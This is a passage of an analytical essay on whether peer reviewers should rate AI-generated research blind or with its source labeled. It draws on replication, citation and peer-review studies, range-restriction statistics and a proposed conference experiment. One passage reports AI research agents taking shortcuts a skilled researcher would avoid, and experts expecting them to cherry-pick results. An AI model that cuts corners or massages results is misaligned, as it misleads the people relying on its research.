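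Pleskac and colleagues recommend anonymous review, which the members also preferred. They argue that names did not improve reliability or validity enough to justify the risk of favoring particular people or groups. UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) reports that they also suggested a lottery among the top submissions, since reviewers can't reliably rank those.

This conclusion depends on which side has the burden of proof. Pleskac and colleagues put it on people who want to show names, as Ballantyne and Celniker do with presumptive blinding. Someone who thought reviewers should normally have all the available information could argue from the same results that nobody has shown that hiding names improves prediction. The case for hiding them would then have to rest on fairness, which is a good reason, rather than on accuracy.

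### From names to AI labels

The same design would work well for AI-generated research. Researchers can send every paper to several blind raters and several who know the source, follow up on all the papers, including rejected ones, and compare both sets of forecasts with the outcomes. Raters would probably disagree about as much as they did here, since the disagreement came from the reviewers and not from the names. A new study will therefore need many raters and, based on the power table, probably a large sample.

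Given Uchida's findings about reviewers' aims, a reviewer might also mark down an AI-generated paper because accepting it won't help a young scientist's career, or because she doubts that anyone could answer questions about it. Those may be sensible reasons to reject a talk, but they don't make the paper less likely to replicate. Researchers who want raters to forecast an outcome should ask for the forecast separately from the raters' opinion on acceptance.

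The finding that the two systems performed similarly is harder to apply to AI labels. The judgment conference's reviewers had only abstracts, so a name could not lead them to inspect the code or data more closely. The experiment therefore could not test one of the main arguments for an AI label, which is that raters can use it to decide what to check.

Author names and AI labels also contain different information. The roughly 1,100 authors in the experiment had their own track records, so a reviewer who knew some of them could rate one submission higher and another lower on that basis. The label "AI-generated" is the same for every AI paper. If reviewers lowered every AI paper's rating by the same amount, the order of those papers would not change, and in a sample of only AI papers, the rescaling used in this experiment would also hide the drop in ratings.

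The label "AI" can also cover very different systems, even within one year, and those systems keep changing. A professor's name, by contrast, referred to the same person in 2018, when reviewers rated the abstracts, and in 2025, when the team finished tracing the publications. If researchers needed another six years to collect outcomes for AI research, they would learn how well raters had judged systems that few people still used.

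## AI-generated research that was rated first and tested afterwards

Researchers can avoid a six-year wait for an outcome by paying someone to carry out an idea soon after a panel has rated it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using ideas from their earlier study. In that study, 79 experts in natural language processing rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI system without knowing which were which. The experts judged the AI ideas significantly more novel and also gave them higher average scores for excitement and expected effectiveness.

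The AI ideas came from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 2024 model that Gupta and Pruthi also used. All the human and AI ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, which kept each one small enough for one person to test within three months.

Si and colleagues then recruited researchers to carry out some of the ideas. Each researcher named a few preferred topics and received a random idea on one of them, with no label showing whether it came from a person or an AI. The researchers could change datasets, models and other details of the experiments, but not the proposed method. Of the 66 who signed up, 43 finished, carrying out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. They spent an average of 103 hours each and handed in their code with a short paper. A new panel of 58 experts rated the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from. Each project got four or five reviews.

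The table gives the average scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, from the panel that read only the ideas and the panel that read the finished projects.

| Criterion | Human: idea | Human: project | AI: idea | AI: project | Extra fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 | 1.04 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 | 1.84 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 | 1.83 |
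| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 | 1.35 |

The AI ideas' overall score fell by 1.98 points, and the human ideas' score fell by 0.63. All four differences in the last column are statistically significant. The AI ideas started 0.79 points ahead overall and finished 0.56 behind, but with only 43 projects, the final gap could be due to chance. The results are good evidence that the AI ideas lost their lead, but much weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

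### Why the AI ideas fell further

The idea panel had to guess whether a method would work, and some reviewers assumed it would. One wrote that an AI idea would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". The project panel could see the results. On its form, an effectiveness score of 6 meant noticeable improvements over existing methods on some datasets, 5 meant mixed results, and 3 meant no significant improvement. The project panel gave the AI methods an average of 4.13, well below the 6.00 the idea panel had expected. For the human methods, the idea panel's average of 4.83 was almost identical to the project panel's.

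Some of the fall might come from how people carried out the ideas. In six projects based on AI ideas, and none based on human ideas, the researcher replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic measure, which at least one reviewer called a weakness. But when Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell by 2.01 points. People also spent less time on the AI ideas, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the human ideas, but reviewers found the two groups' code equally good and about equally faithful to the original ideas.

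The novelty scores are harder to explain, because running an experiment can't make an idea less original. Yet the AI ideas' scores fell by a point, while the human ideas' scores didn't drop. Perhaps the project reviewers found earlier papers that the idea panel had missed, as Gupta and Pruthi's experts did. Or perhaps disappointing results lowered the reviewers' opinion of the whole project, in which case the novelty score partly measures the same disappointment as the other scores.

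### How large a deduction would have helped

Suppose someone had used the idea panel's overall scores to forecast the project panel's scores. Subtracting 0.63 points from every idea would correct for the general drop, but the AI ideas would still be 1.35 points too high on average. A panel that knew the source and deducted another 1.35 points from the AI ideas would have made better forecasts. By the earlier rule for constant deductions, any extra deduction up to 2.7 points would have reduced the average squared error. If the two kinds of project were equally good and the human projects' final lead was due to chance, the right extra deduction would have been 0.79 points, enough to cancel the AI ideas' initial lead.

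This is the clearest evidence so far that blind raters can miss something about AI work that knowing its source would have helped them predict. It counts against Ballantyne and Celniker's presumptive blinding, at least for untested ideas from this model.

Deducting the same amount from every AI idea's score would still not have helped anyone choose among the AI ideas. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 across the 24 AI ideas and 0.16 across the 19 human ideas. These samples are tiny, and a rough 95% interval for the AI ideas runs from −0.48 to 0.32, so the blind ratings may have been somewhat useful or misleading. AI ideas that the idea panel rated as more exciting tended to get lower excitement ratings from the project panel (a correlation of −0.32), which could also be chance. If the blind ratings do predict so little, the best forecast for any AI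 idea is close to the average result for AI ideas, whatever its rating.

### What the experiment leaves open about labels

Si and colleagues told neither panel which ideas came from AI, so we don't know how labels would have changed the scores. A labeled panel might have taken a fifth of a point off the AI ideas, or three points, which would have been worse than no deduction. It might also have marked down the wrong ideas, or raised scores out of enthusiasm for AI. The experiment shows only that the blind ratings contained an error that labels could have corrected.

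The outcome was also another rating. The project panel had far more information than the idea panel, but nobody repeated the experiments or searched the projects systematically for mistakes. Si and colleagues let the researchers publish their projects, and several have submitted papers based on theirs, but anyone who publishes must disclose whether the idea came from a person or an AI. Later outcomes such as citations therefore won't be blind measures, because people who cite the papers will know the source or can easily find it out.

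The deduction applies to ideas that nobody has tested, whereas conference reviewers mostly rate finished papers, where the results are reported and some of the weakness is already visible. The project panel also saw results, but nobody tested the projects any further, so it is unknown whether the panel was still too generous to the AI ones.

Finally, the AI ideas came from a model more than two years old. Chen and colleagues found that newer models' ideas still differ in kind from human ones, but they did not test whether blind raters overrate the newer models' ideas. The right deduction from blind ratings of AI ideas could now be smaller, larger or zero.

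### Cheaper tests from 2026

Each project cost about $2,700, excluding computing, at the rates Si and colleagues paid. Other researchers have looked for outcomes that don't require anyone to carry out the projects. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) checked whether somebody else later published something similar. A language model proposed 100 ideas with access to papers from before June 2023 and 100 without any papers. Jiang compared the ideas with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. An idea scored zero if no paper was similar enough. Otherwise it got the score of its highest-scoring match, based on that paper's citations and whether a top conference had published it.

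A second language model rated the same ideas. Among those generated with access to papers, ideas with higher novelty ratings tended to get lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.29), and so did ideas with higher ratings for expected impact (−0.22). Only ideas with higher feasibility ratings tended to get higher scores (0.25). For the other 100 ideas, no correlation was significant.

Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound new. That may be true, but the measure makes this result likely either way, because an idea that resembles no later paper scores zero however good it is. Jiang acknowledges this bias. Another problem is that the model that proposed the ideas was trained on data up to December 2023, so its training data may include papers from the first six months of the period it was meant to predict.

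No human rated these ideas, and language models are poor substitutes for an expert panel. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, three models rated research ideas that human experts had also rated, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' on any criterion. Their scores bunched together in the upper middle of the scale. *FAME* (2026) reports that language models can't reliably tell papers that became influential from ordinary ones. According to *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, an AI reviewer scored accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than rejected ones, while the gap in human reviewers' scores was 1.52. (The human figure is flattering, since reviewers' scores normally help decide which papers get in.)

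A judge who reads only the text of an idea may not notice whether anyone has tested it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) describes a blind study of 26 pairs of ideas, each made up of a version that somebody had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tried. A judge who read only the final text rated the untested rewrite higher in ten of the pairs, and access to related literature did not prevent this. The tested idea isn't necessarily the better one, so ten out of 26 is not an error rate. The result is consistent with what happened to Si and colleagues' idea panel.

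*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) did use human raters, and much newer models. It introduced a method that looks for research directions that fit together but that no existing group of researchers is likely to propose, and compared the method's ideas with ideas chosen by Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Blind human raters gave the new method the same average rating as its strongest competitor. An automated research pipeline also turned ideas into research reports, and the new method did better in blind evaluations of those reports. If that difference is real, the people who rated the ideas did not detect it. But every idea came from a computer, so an "AI-generated" label would have applied to all of them.

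Even real experiments are an uncertain test of an idea because, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, their results also depend on the skill of whoever carries them out. *The Implementation Lottery* (2026) argues that a good result from one program is a reason to reuse that program, but that ranking the idea requires new implementations. Si and colleagues had one person carry out each idea. Random assignment makes the comparison between the AI and human groups fair, but a good idea could still score badly if it went to a careless programmer. This may partly explain why idea scores correlated only weakly with project scores. If so, the idea panel judged better than the correlation suggests.

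### Reviewers who knew the source, or suspected it

In three well-known cases, reviewers of AI-written papers knew or partly knew what they were reading.

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI system wrote three papers for an ICLR 2025 workshop that received 43 submissions. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could decline to review such papers. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), one of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The team then withdrew that paper, as agreed with the organizers beforehand.

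These ratings were blind, but every reviewer had a reason to be suspicious of every paper. Reviewers could also decline to take part, and if those who most distrust AI work did so, the rest were probably kinder to it than a normal panel would be.

One acceptance out of three is weak evidence of quality. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist quoted in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, put the workshop's acceptance rate at 70%. At that rate, three ordinary submissions would have a 22% chance of producing at most one acceptance. The team concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference, but this labeled judgment can't be compared with the workshop reviewers' because it applied a higher standard. Scientific American also lists hallucinated references and duplicated figures among the system's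 faults. Without the same search of the other 40 submissions, we can't tell whether the reviewers missed more faults in the AI papers than in the human ones. The accepted paper was withdrawn, so it couldn't collect citations as an ordinary workshop paper, and anyone who cites it now probably does so because an AI wrote it.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI as its main author and to state how much of the work AI had done at each stage (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). It had no blind panel. Three language models scored the 253 complete submissions. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 out of 6 also went to a human expert, and the organizers accepted 48.

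Papers whose authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage made up 23.3% of the submissions but only 14.9% of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work involved more human help. If the reviewers read the authors' statements about AI's contribution, they may instead have marked down the most automated papers. The gap could also be due to chance, since only about seven such papers were accepted. We can't tell which explanation is right from acceptance, because the organizers based it on the ratings.

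The conference produced one outcome that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers. An automated checker searched the web for every reference in every submission and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in about 56% of the submissions. The checker treated all papers alike, so this is close to an equal-effort error search, though for only one kind of error. Bianchi and colleagues don't report whether higher-scoring papers had fewer flags. Someone could work this out from the public papers and reviews, but it would show only how well *labeled* ratings predicted the errors.

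Readers also can't tell from an acceptance how many attempts it took. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) had a set of AI agents try to produce four papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and Agents4Science accepted the fourth.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, distrust blind peer review of AI-written papers, partly because a developer can submit many cheap papers and mention only the successes, and a blind reviewer with a few hours may not find out whether a result is correct. They therefore gave the research questions behind two unpublished human papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers, knowing that AI had written them, and gave one 2 out of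 6 and the other 1.

No comparable human reviewer rated the papers blind, and there is no later outcome to compare with the ratings. The reviewers had also spent months on their own answers to the same questions, so a low score could reflect the label, a preference for their own approach, or bad papers. Kirgis and colleagues concede that the lack of blinding is not ideal, but they consider the papers unambiguously poor. They are probably right. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same criticisms and never recommended acceptance. It was milder than the human reviewers and mostly returned a "weak reject", but that gap can't be attributed to the label because a language model and a specialist differ in too many other ways. There were also only two papers, and both were rejected, so there is no ranking to predict.

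Before sharing any results, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators to predict how the agents would do. The collaborators had no paper to rate but knew that an AI would do the work, so their answers show what well-informed people expected from the source alone. Their median probability that a paper would earn at least a weak accept was 30%, which looks sensible given the two rejections. Ten of the twelve correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid.

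They were less successful at predicting the work's other faults. Nine of the eleven who answered expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, but the agents overcame all but one technical obstacle. Seven of the eleven expected the agents to cherry-pick or massage their results. One reviewer did complain of choices made after the fact, but Kirgis and colleagues found agents in the logs dropping attractive claims in favor of negative results. The worst faults were small or artificial datasets and promising ideas that the agents gave up on too early. A rater who used the label to decide what to check might well have looked for broken code instead of these faults.

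## Works whose outcome is never seen or not seen yet

Most research has no outcome that researchers can check a rating against. Replication teams work from published papers, so nobody repeats the experiments in a rejected submission, and an idea that nobody carries out has no results. Other outcomes take time to appear, and a paper posted last month may end up with a thousand citations or none.

Outcomes can be missing because a work was rejected or because its results are delayed, and the works with known outcomes are rarely a fair sample of the works that panels rated. Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026) describes SCORE, a program in which 865 researchers analyzed nearly 3,900 social science articles from 62 journals. Editors had already accepted all of those articles. At Agents4Science, human experts received only the submissions that language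 models had scored highly enough.

### How a gate makes its own ratings look worse

Suppose blind and labeled ratings predict a later outcome equally well. Across all submissions, each correlates 0.40 with the outcome, and the two correlate 0.50 with each other. A venue accepts the 20% of papers with the highest labeled ratings, and researchers later collect outcomes only for those papers.

| Ratings | All submissions | Top 20% by labeled rating | Top 20% by the average of both |
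|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Labeled | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The blind ratings look clearly better in the middle column because the venue selected papers by their labeled ratings. Every accepted paper has a high labeled rating, so those ratings vary little and can't predict much about how the papers differ. The blind ratings of the same papers vary almost as much as they did before selection. If the venue had selected papers by their blind ratings instead, the two numbers would have been reversed.

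Psychologists call this *range restriction*. If *r* is a rating's correlation with the outcome across all submissions, and the venue selects on that same rating, then

correlation among selected papers = *ur* / √(1 − *r*²(1 − *u*²))

where *u* is the standard deviation of the rating among the selected papers divided by its standard deviation among all papers. For the top 20% of a bell curve, *u* is 0.47, which turns 0.40 into 0.20.

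The blind ratings lose less because the venue selected on them only indirectly. Write *k* for 1 − *u*², which is 0.78 here. Their correlation among the selected papers is

(0.40 − *k* × 0.50 × 0.40) / √((1 − *k* × 0.50²)(1 − *k* × 0.40²)) = 0.29

Both formulas rearrange ones that the psychologist Robert Thorndike devised to do the reverse, which is to estimate the correlation among all applicants from the correlation among those selected. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives his versions.

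The bias is large compared with any difference a label is likely to make. In this example, labeled ratings would need a true correlation of 0.49 with the outcome to appear as predictive as blind ratings with a true correlation of 0.40.

Accepting papers on the average of both panels' ratings treats the panels equally, but it lowers both correlations to 0.15. It also makes the panels appear to contradict each other, because a paper that one panel rated poorly gets in only if the other rated it very highly. Among accepted papers, the correlation between the panels falls from 0.50 to −0.21. Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe (2017), in *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test*, simulated a medical school that admits 20% of its applicants on the sum of an entrance test and school grades. Test scores and grades were unrelated among applicants but had a correlation of −0.71 among admitted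 students, and the test's correlation with later success dropped from 0.57 to 0.37.

Selection biases the comparison of calibration the other way, in favor of the labeled panel. Suppose each panel turns its ratings into the best forecasts it can, and the venue again selects on the labeled ratings. The accepted papers then turn out 0.56 standard deviations better than the average submission. The labeled panel predicts exactly that, but the blind panel predicts only 0.28 because it doesn't know that the labeled panel rated these papers highly. A researcher who studied only accepted papers would therefore report that the blind panel ranks papers better and the labeled panel is better calibrated, even though the panels are equally good at both across all submissions.

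### The dispute over NIH scores

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research in the United States, gives grant applications percentile scores, with lower scores for better applications. An analysis of more than 130,000 funded grants concluded that the scores work, finding that among applicants with similar records, a score one standard deviation worse went with about 15% fewer citations to the resulting papers. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) challenged that analysis in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*.

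Fang and colleagues analyzed only the 102,740 grants in the same data with scores of 20 or better. Within that group, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. If you picked one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even among grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

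Range restriction accounts for some of the disagreement. The scores in the full data have a standard deviation of 10.2, and keeping only scores of 20 or lower reduces it to about 5.6. Fang and colleagues' result corresponds to a correlation of 0.09 between score and citations. Correcting for the restricted range with Thorndike's formula raises this to about 0.16 for the full set of funded grants, which is still weak.

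I wouldn't trust the same formula to estimate how well the scores would predict outcomes across all applications, funded or not. Percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29, which gives an estimate of 0.42, but the data show a reason to doubt it.

Among the grants with good scores, each percentile point worse went with about 10 fewer citations, and the average funded grant had 291. A straight line with that slope would reach zero citations before halfway down the scale, so the relationship must flatten out somewhere among the applications that the NIH rejected, but the formula assumes a constant slope.

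The two analyses answer different questions. The NIH now rarely funds applications with scores worse than 20, so Fang and colleagues are right that a funder should care how well the scores rank applications at 20 or better. They suggest choosing among those applications by lottery. But a weak correlation among the best applications doesn't show that reviewers can't tell good proposals from bad ones.

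In *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, Lindner and Nakamura (2015) argue that no study of funded grants can settle whether review scores predict how research turns out. Both worked at the NIH center that manages most of the agency's peer review. The NIH funded 17.4% of 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of those it funded had scores of 30 or better (lower is better). It also funded a few applications with worse scores, including about 3% of those between 35 and 40, but staff chose them because they stood out. Staff also negotiated changes with applicants, so the funded research differed from the proposals that reviewers had scored.

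The same thing could happen with AI papers. If someone replicates a paper that a panel rated poorly, the paper probably has strengths that the panel missed. A few such papers would make the low ratings look less accurate than they are.

Lindner and Nakamura also give an example from Thorndike, who developed a test to predict who would complete pilot training. Test scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success among all applicants but only 0.18 among the top-scoring 13%. The formula above gives about 0.34 for that group. Part of the difference may arise because a trainee either passes or fails, while the formula assumes a continuous outcome.

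### Accepted and rejected papers at NeurIPS

Cortes and Lawrence (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021) had an advantage over the NIH researchers because rejected papers often appear elsewhere. They had chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, which accepted 414 of 1,678 submissions. Seven years later, they looked up how often other papers had cited each submission.

Among the accepted papers, review scores had a correlation of only 0.051 with citations (on a logarithmic scale), which could easily be due to chance. Among the 680 rejected papers that the researchers could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They conclude that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) instead attributes the low correlation for accepted papers to range restriction.

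A rough calculation suggests that range restriction explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. If scores follow a bell curve and the conference accepted the top quarter, a correlation of 0.22 among rejected papers implies about 0.29 among all submissions and 0.15 among accepted ones. The observed 0.051 is about two standard errors below 0.15, which is weak evidence that something else contributes. The calculation also assumes that the 680 traced papers are typical of all 1,264 rejections.

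Acceptance may also have affected how often a paper was cited. NeurIPS gives accepted papers an audience that rejected papers have to find elsewhere, so a citation gap between the two groups reflects both the reviewers' judgment and the publicity. Even so, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Range restriction can't explain every weak result. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared 8,586 accepted and 13,716 rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025 on disruptiveness, which is roughly how far later work departs from what came before a paper. The two groups' averages were almost identical, and a slightly larger share of the rejected papers was in the most disruptive tenth (10.3% compared with 9.5%). Because this comparison includes rejected papers, reviewers' scores are probably poor predictors of disruptiveness,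 at least as measured here.

### Getting outcomes for the rest

The cleanest remedy is to follow up a random sample of everything the panels rated. Lindner and Nakamura conclude that a proper test of NIH review would require funding projects at random across the whole range of scores. Zimmermann and colleagues mention a study of learner drivers that did something similar by letting people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway.

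Random follow-up is valid only if the sampled works get outcomes. If replication teams give up on the difficult papers, the remaining ones are no longer a random sample. The sample also needs to be large. With 100 papers, a correlation of 0.40 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.55, which is too wide to tell two similar panels apart.

It takes less work to follow up a larger share of some groups of papers than others and correct for the difference. Suppose a venue receives 1,000 papers and follows up all 200 that it accepts, plus a random 80 of the 800 that it rejects. Of the accepted papers, 120 replicate, and of the 80 rejected ones, 24 do. Pooling them gives a replication rate of 144 out of 280, or 51%. But each rejected paper had a one-in-ten chance of follow-up and should count ten times, which gives 120 + 240 successes out of 1,000, or 36%. An analyst can use the same weights when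 computing both panels' correlations and Brier scores.

Weighting works only if every paper has a known chance of follow-up above zero. If the venue never follows up papers rated below 3, weighting cannot show how they turned out. Large weights also make estimates less precise, because one surprising paper counts as ten. In this example, the standard error of the replication rate is about 4 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for 280 papers drawn at random from the whole thousand.

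When nobody planned the follow-up, statisticians can try to fill in the missing outcomes. In *multiple imputation*, a computer uses the observed papers to estimate the probability of each missing outcome, fills the gaps with plausible values many times, and averages the results. Pfaffel and colleagues found in simulations that, for yes-or-no outcomes, this worked better than Thorndike's formulas. The method also estimates the share of all the works that would have succeeded. Calibration depends on that share, and the success rate of selected works usually overstates it.

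Imputation relies on the strong assumption that the recorded data explain why an outcome is missing. This holds when work was selected by a known rating, but not when an editor selected it on an unrecorded hunch that had some predictive value. Correcting for missing outcomes also adds error. In Zimmermann and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 applicants, the best methods typically missed the true correlation by about 0.04 when the school admitted 30% and by about 0.10 when it admitted 10%. An error of 0.10 could obscure the difference between a blind and a labeled panel.

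Researchers can also trace finished papers that were rejected, as Cortes and Lawrence did. This is worth doing because some rejected papers become highly cited. According to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), 22 submissions to ICML 2023, a machine-learning conference, gained more than 150 citations, and 7 of them had been rejected. *ReviewGuard* (2026) followed 2,365 papers that appeared elsewhere after a rejection.

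Papers that nobody can find probably would not have fared like the ones that were found, because authors presumably abandon their weakest work more often. Tracing does not account for this difference, and Cortes and Lawrence found no trace of 584 rejected papers, 46% of the total. Some authors also change the title, and some fix the flaws that reviewers pointed out, so the outcome is that of a better paper than the one the panel rated. Ideas that nobody has carried out have no outcome to trace. Si and colleagues paid people to carry them out, though about a third of those who signed up never finished.

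### How long outcomes take

Papers start collecting citations early, but the counts take years to become informative. Because early counts vary so much, Hoepner and colleagues left out conferences from 2024 onward so that every paper had been out for at least a year. Uchida waited five years, and Cortes and Lawrence waited seven.

Replication can be much slower. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, part of the SCORE program, appeared in April 2026 and tested papers from 2009 to 2018, so its results came seven to seventeen years after those papers were published. Most of that time passed before anyone began the replications, and replicating a small computational study might take weeks. The researchers in Si and colleagues' study had only three months for each project.

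Use by others has no typical schedule. The earlier NIH analysis counted patents that built on grants awarded up to 2008, with the caveat that many grants without a patent might still lead to one. Publication is normally the first of these events, but even so, papers from the judgment conference continued to trickle out for more than six years.

Errors in a paper may surface immediately or never. The automated checker at Agents4Science flagged suspicious references as soon as someone ran it. SCORE's teams could not always reproduce the numbers reported in social science papers that were at least seven years old. The New York Times (2026) reports that such failures can come from mistakes in formatting data or writing programs.

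### No error found yet

A paper with no known error may be sound, or it may contain a mistake that no one has found yet. Counting every such paper as a success overstates the success rate of the newest work most, because readers have had the least time to find its mistakes.

*Survival analysis*, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, avoids this by counting each paper only for the period in which someone could have found an error. Suppose 100 AI papers came out two years ago and another 100 one year ago. Readers find errors in 20 of the 200 papers during their first year. Of the older papers, 90 reach the end of that year with no known errors, and readers find errors in 18 of those 90 during the second year.

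Readers found errors in 38 of 200 papers, or 19%, but the newer papers haven't had a second year. The survival estimate accounts for this by multiplying the chances of getting through each year without a reader finding an error: 180/200 for the first and 72/90 for the second, or 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72. By this estimate, readers find errors in about 28% of papers within two years.

To compare panels, an analyst can take pairs of papers and check how often each panel gave the lower rating to the paper whose error was found sooner after publication. If paper A's error was found after six months and paper B has gone two years without one, the analyst can use the pair. If B is only three months old, the pair has to be left out for now, because an error in B could still be found before it reaches six months.

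The standard method assumes that new papers will fare in their second year as older papers did in theirs. This is doubtful for AI research because the newer papers probably come from newer systems. An analyst can estimate a separate curve for each system, but the newest systems have no second-year data yet.

Survival analysis also measures when people discover errors, which depends on how hard they look. A curve that flattens after three years could mean that the remaining papers are sound or that people have stopped reading them.

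A study that stops after a year could also miss most of the advantage of source labels, if they have one. The errors that readers find in the first few months are mostly the easy ones, and a careful blind rater may well have caught those too. The case for showing the source rests on weaknesses that don't show in the text, and these are likely to surface late.

### Early stand-ins for late outcomes

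Instead of waiting for an outcome, researchers can use an early measure that predicts it. Finding such measures was part of SCORE's purpose. *systematizing confidence in open research and evidence score* (2026) explains that replication takes so much time and effort that quick, accurate indicators of credibility could speed up research.

A stand-in has to do more than correlate with the late outcome. The condition for using one to compare panels is that once you know the stand-in, the ratings tell you nothing more about the late outcome. If that holds and the relationships are linear, then

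correlation of rating with late outcome = correlation of rating with stand-in × correlation of stand-in with late outcome

The last term is the same for both panels, so the panel that better predicts the stand-in also better predicts the late outcome.

Suppose the stand-in is a quick rerun of each paper's code, the late outcome is a full replication on new data, and the two have a correlation of 0.60. The labeled panel knows that an AI ran the experiments, and it checks for test data that leaked into training. Only the replication can expose such a leak.

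| Ratings | Correlation with rerun | Implied correlation with replication | Actual correlation with replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Labeled | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Here the labeled ratings still correlate at 0.20 with replication after accounting for the rerun, which is enough to reverse the result. Using the stand-in to compare the panels therefore leads to choosing the wrong one, even though the stand-in predicts replication quite well.

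Researchers can test the condition on older papers that have both measures, but the relationship between the measures also has to hold for later papers. A result from NeurIPS 2014 illustrates how it might change. Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews had a correlation of 0.25 with accepted papers' citations, and it predicted citations better than their quality scores did. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers felt more confident about clearly written papers, which people then cited more. If so, confidence might be a useful stand-in for judging human papers from 2014, but it could fail for papers by a language model that writes clearly about everything.

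Forecasts of replication could also stand in for an outcome that hasn't been seen. Population Association of America's *collection of papers reporting score outcomes* (2026) describes human experts in SCORE as reasonably accurate at forecasting replication, while The New York Times reports that AI predictions were better than random but far from perfect. But using experts' forecasts to judge a panel of experts is circular, because forecasters will tend to agree with the labeled panel if they know the source and with the blind panel if they don't.

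### What changes during the wait

Human research changes slowly enough that a seven-year-old result about reviewers is probably still useful, but AI systems change much faster. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its AI research led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26% in the six months to August 2026. A study that rated papers by AI systems that August and then waited seven years for citations, as the NeurIPS chairs did, would report in 2033 on systems long out of use.

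Even a much shorter wait could be too long. In the earlier example, the deduction that helped when the gap was 1 point did harm when the gap was below about 0.47. If the gap halved every year, it would fall to that level in about thirteen months. A study could then correctly find that labels had helped, but a venue that adopted them because of that finding would get worse ratings.

A labeled rating depends on what the rater believes about AI at the time, and those beliefs may change with the news, the rater's own experience with the tools, or the results of the study itself. Blind ratings depend less on such beliefs, although a rater who has read many fluent but empty AI papers may stop giving credit for fluency. Findings about labeled ratings will therefore probably go out of date sooner. Asking new raters to score the old papers doesn't fully solve this, because by then some of them may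 know how the papers turned out.

Researchers could instead study only work whose outcomes arrive within months, such as small computational experiments and proofs that a computer can check. That would keep the results current but introduce another selection effect. A label might help raters judge a clinical study or a survey, where the text leaves out much of what went wrong, but make no difference for a paper whose code anyone can run in an afternoon.

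## How a decisive test could be run

A large machine-learning conference could run the missing comparison on its own submissions. At the rate Leysen and colleagues found in their ICLR 2027 sample, a conference with 18,000 submissions would receive about 2,700 papers in which an AI did some of the research largely on its own. The organizers could make a blind copy of a paper by removing its AI-use section and any other mention of AI tools.

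Researchers could choose 460 papers in which an AI did much of the research and 460 in which people did. Six raters would judge each paper without knowing its source, and six others would judge it with its source labeled. Replication teams would then test all 920 papers, including those the conference rejects. If each replication takes about three months, the study could finish in little more than a year.

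### Choosing and labeling the papers

The organizers should draw both groups at random before anyone decides which papers to accept. The human papers are harder to define than the AI ones because no paper in that sample reported doing without AI. The human group could consist of papers like the 98 in which AI helped only with text, code or similar chores. Another 37 reported AI advice on matters such as ideas, experimental design or the meaning of the results. Papers like these fall between the two groups, and leaving them out would make the comparison clearer.

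Authors may also understate what the AI did. Leysen and colleagues cite an estimate by He and Bu that, in journals in early 2025, about 40 articles bore statistical traces of AI use for each one whose authors disclosed it. If many authors understated the AI's role, the study would label some AI papers "human" and treat those labels as true. The organizers could ask authors for a fuller account in confidence, promise that it won't affect the decision, and check a random sample of the accounts against the AI systems' logs.

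That account should also record how much a person checked, because reading the final text is a much weaker check than rerunning the code or examining every step. The label can then give the same kinds of facts about each paper in a fixed form, such as "An AI system designed and ran the experiments. The authors reran the code."

The organizers should leave out papers that are already online, because raters can look them up. Zhao and colleagues used the same distinction to separate open papers from blind ones.

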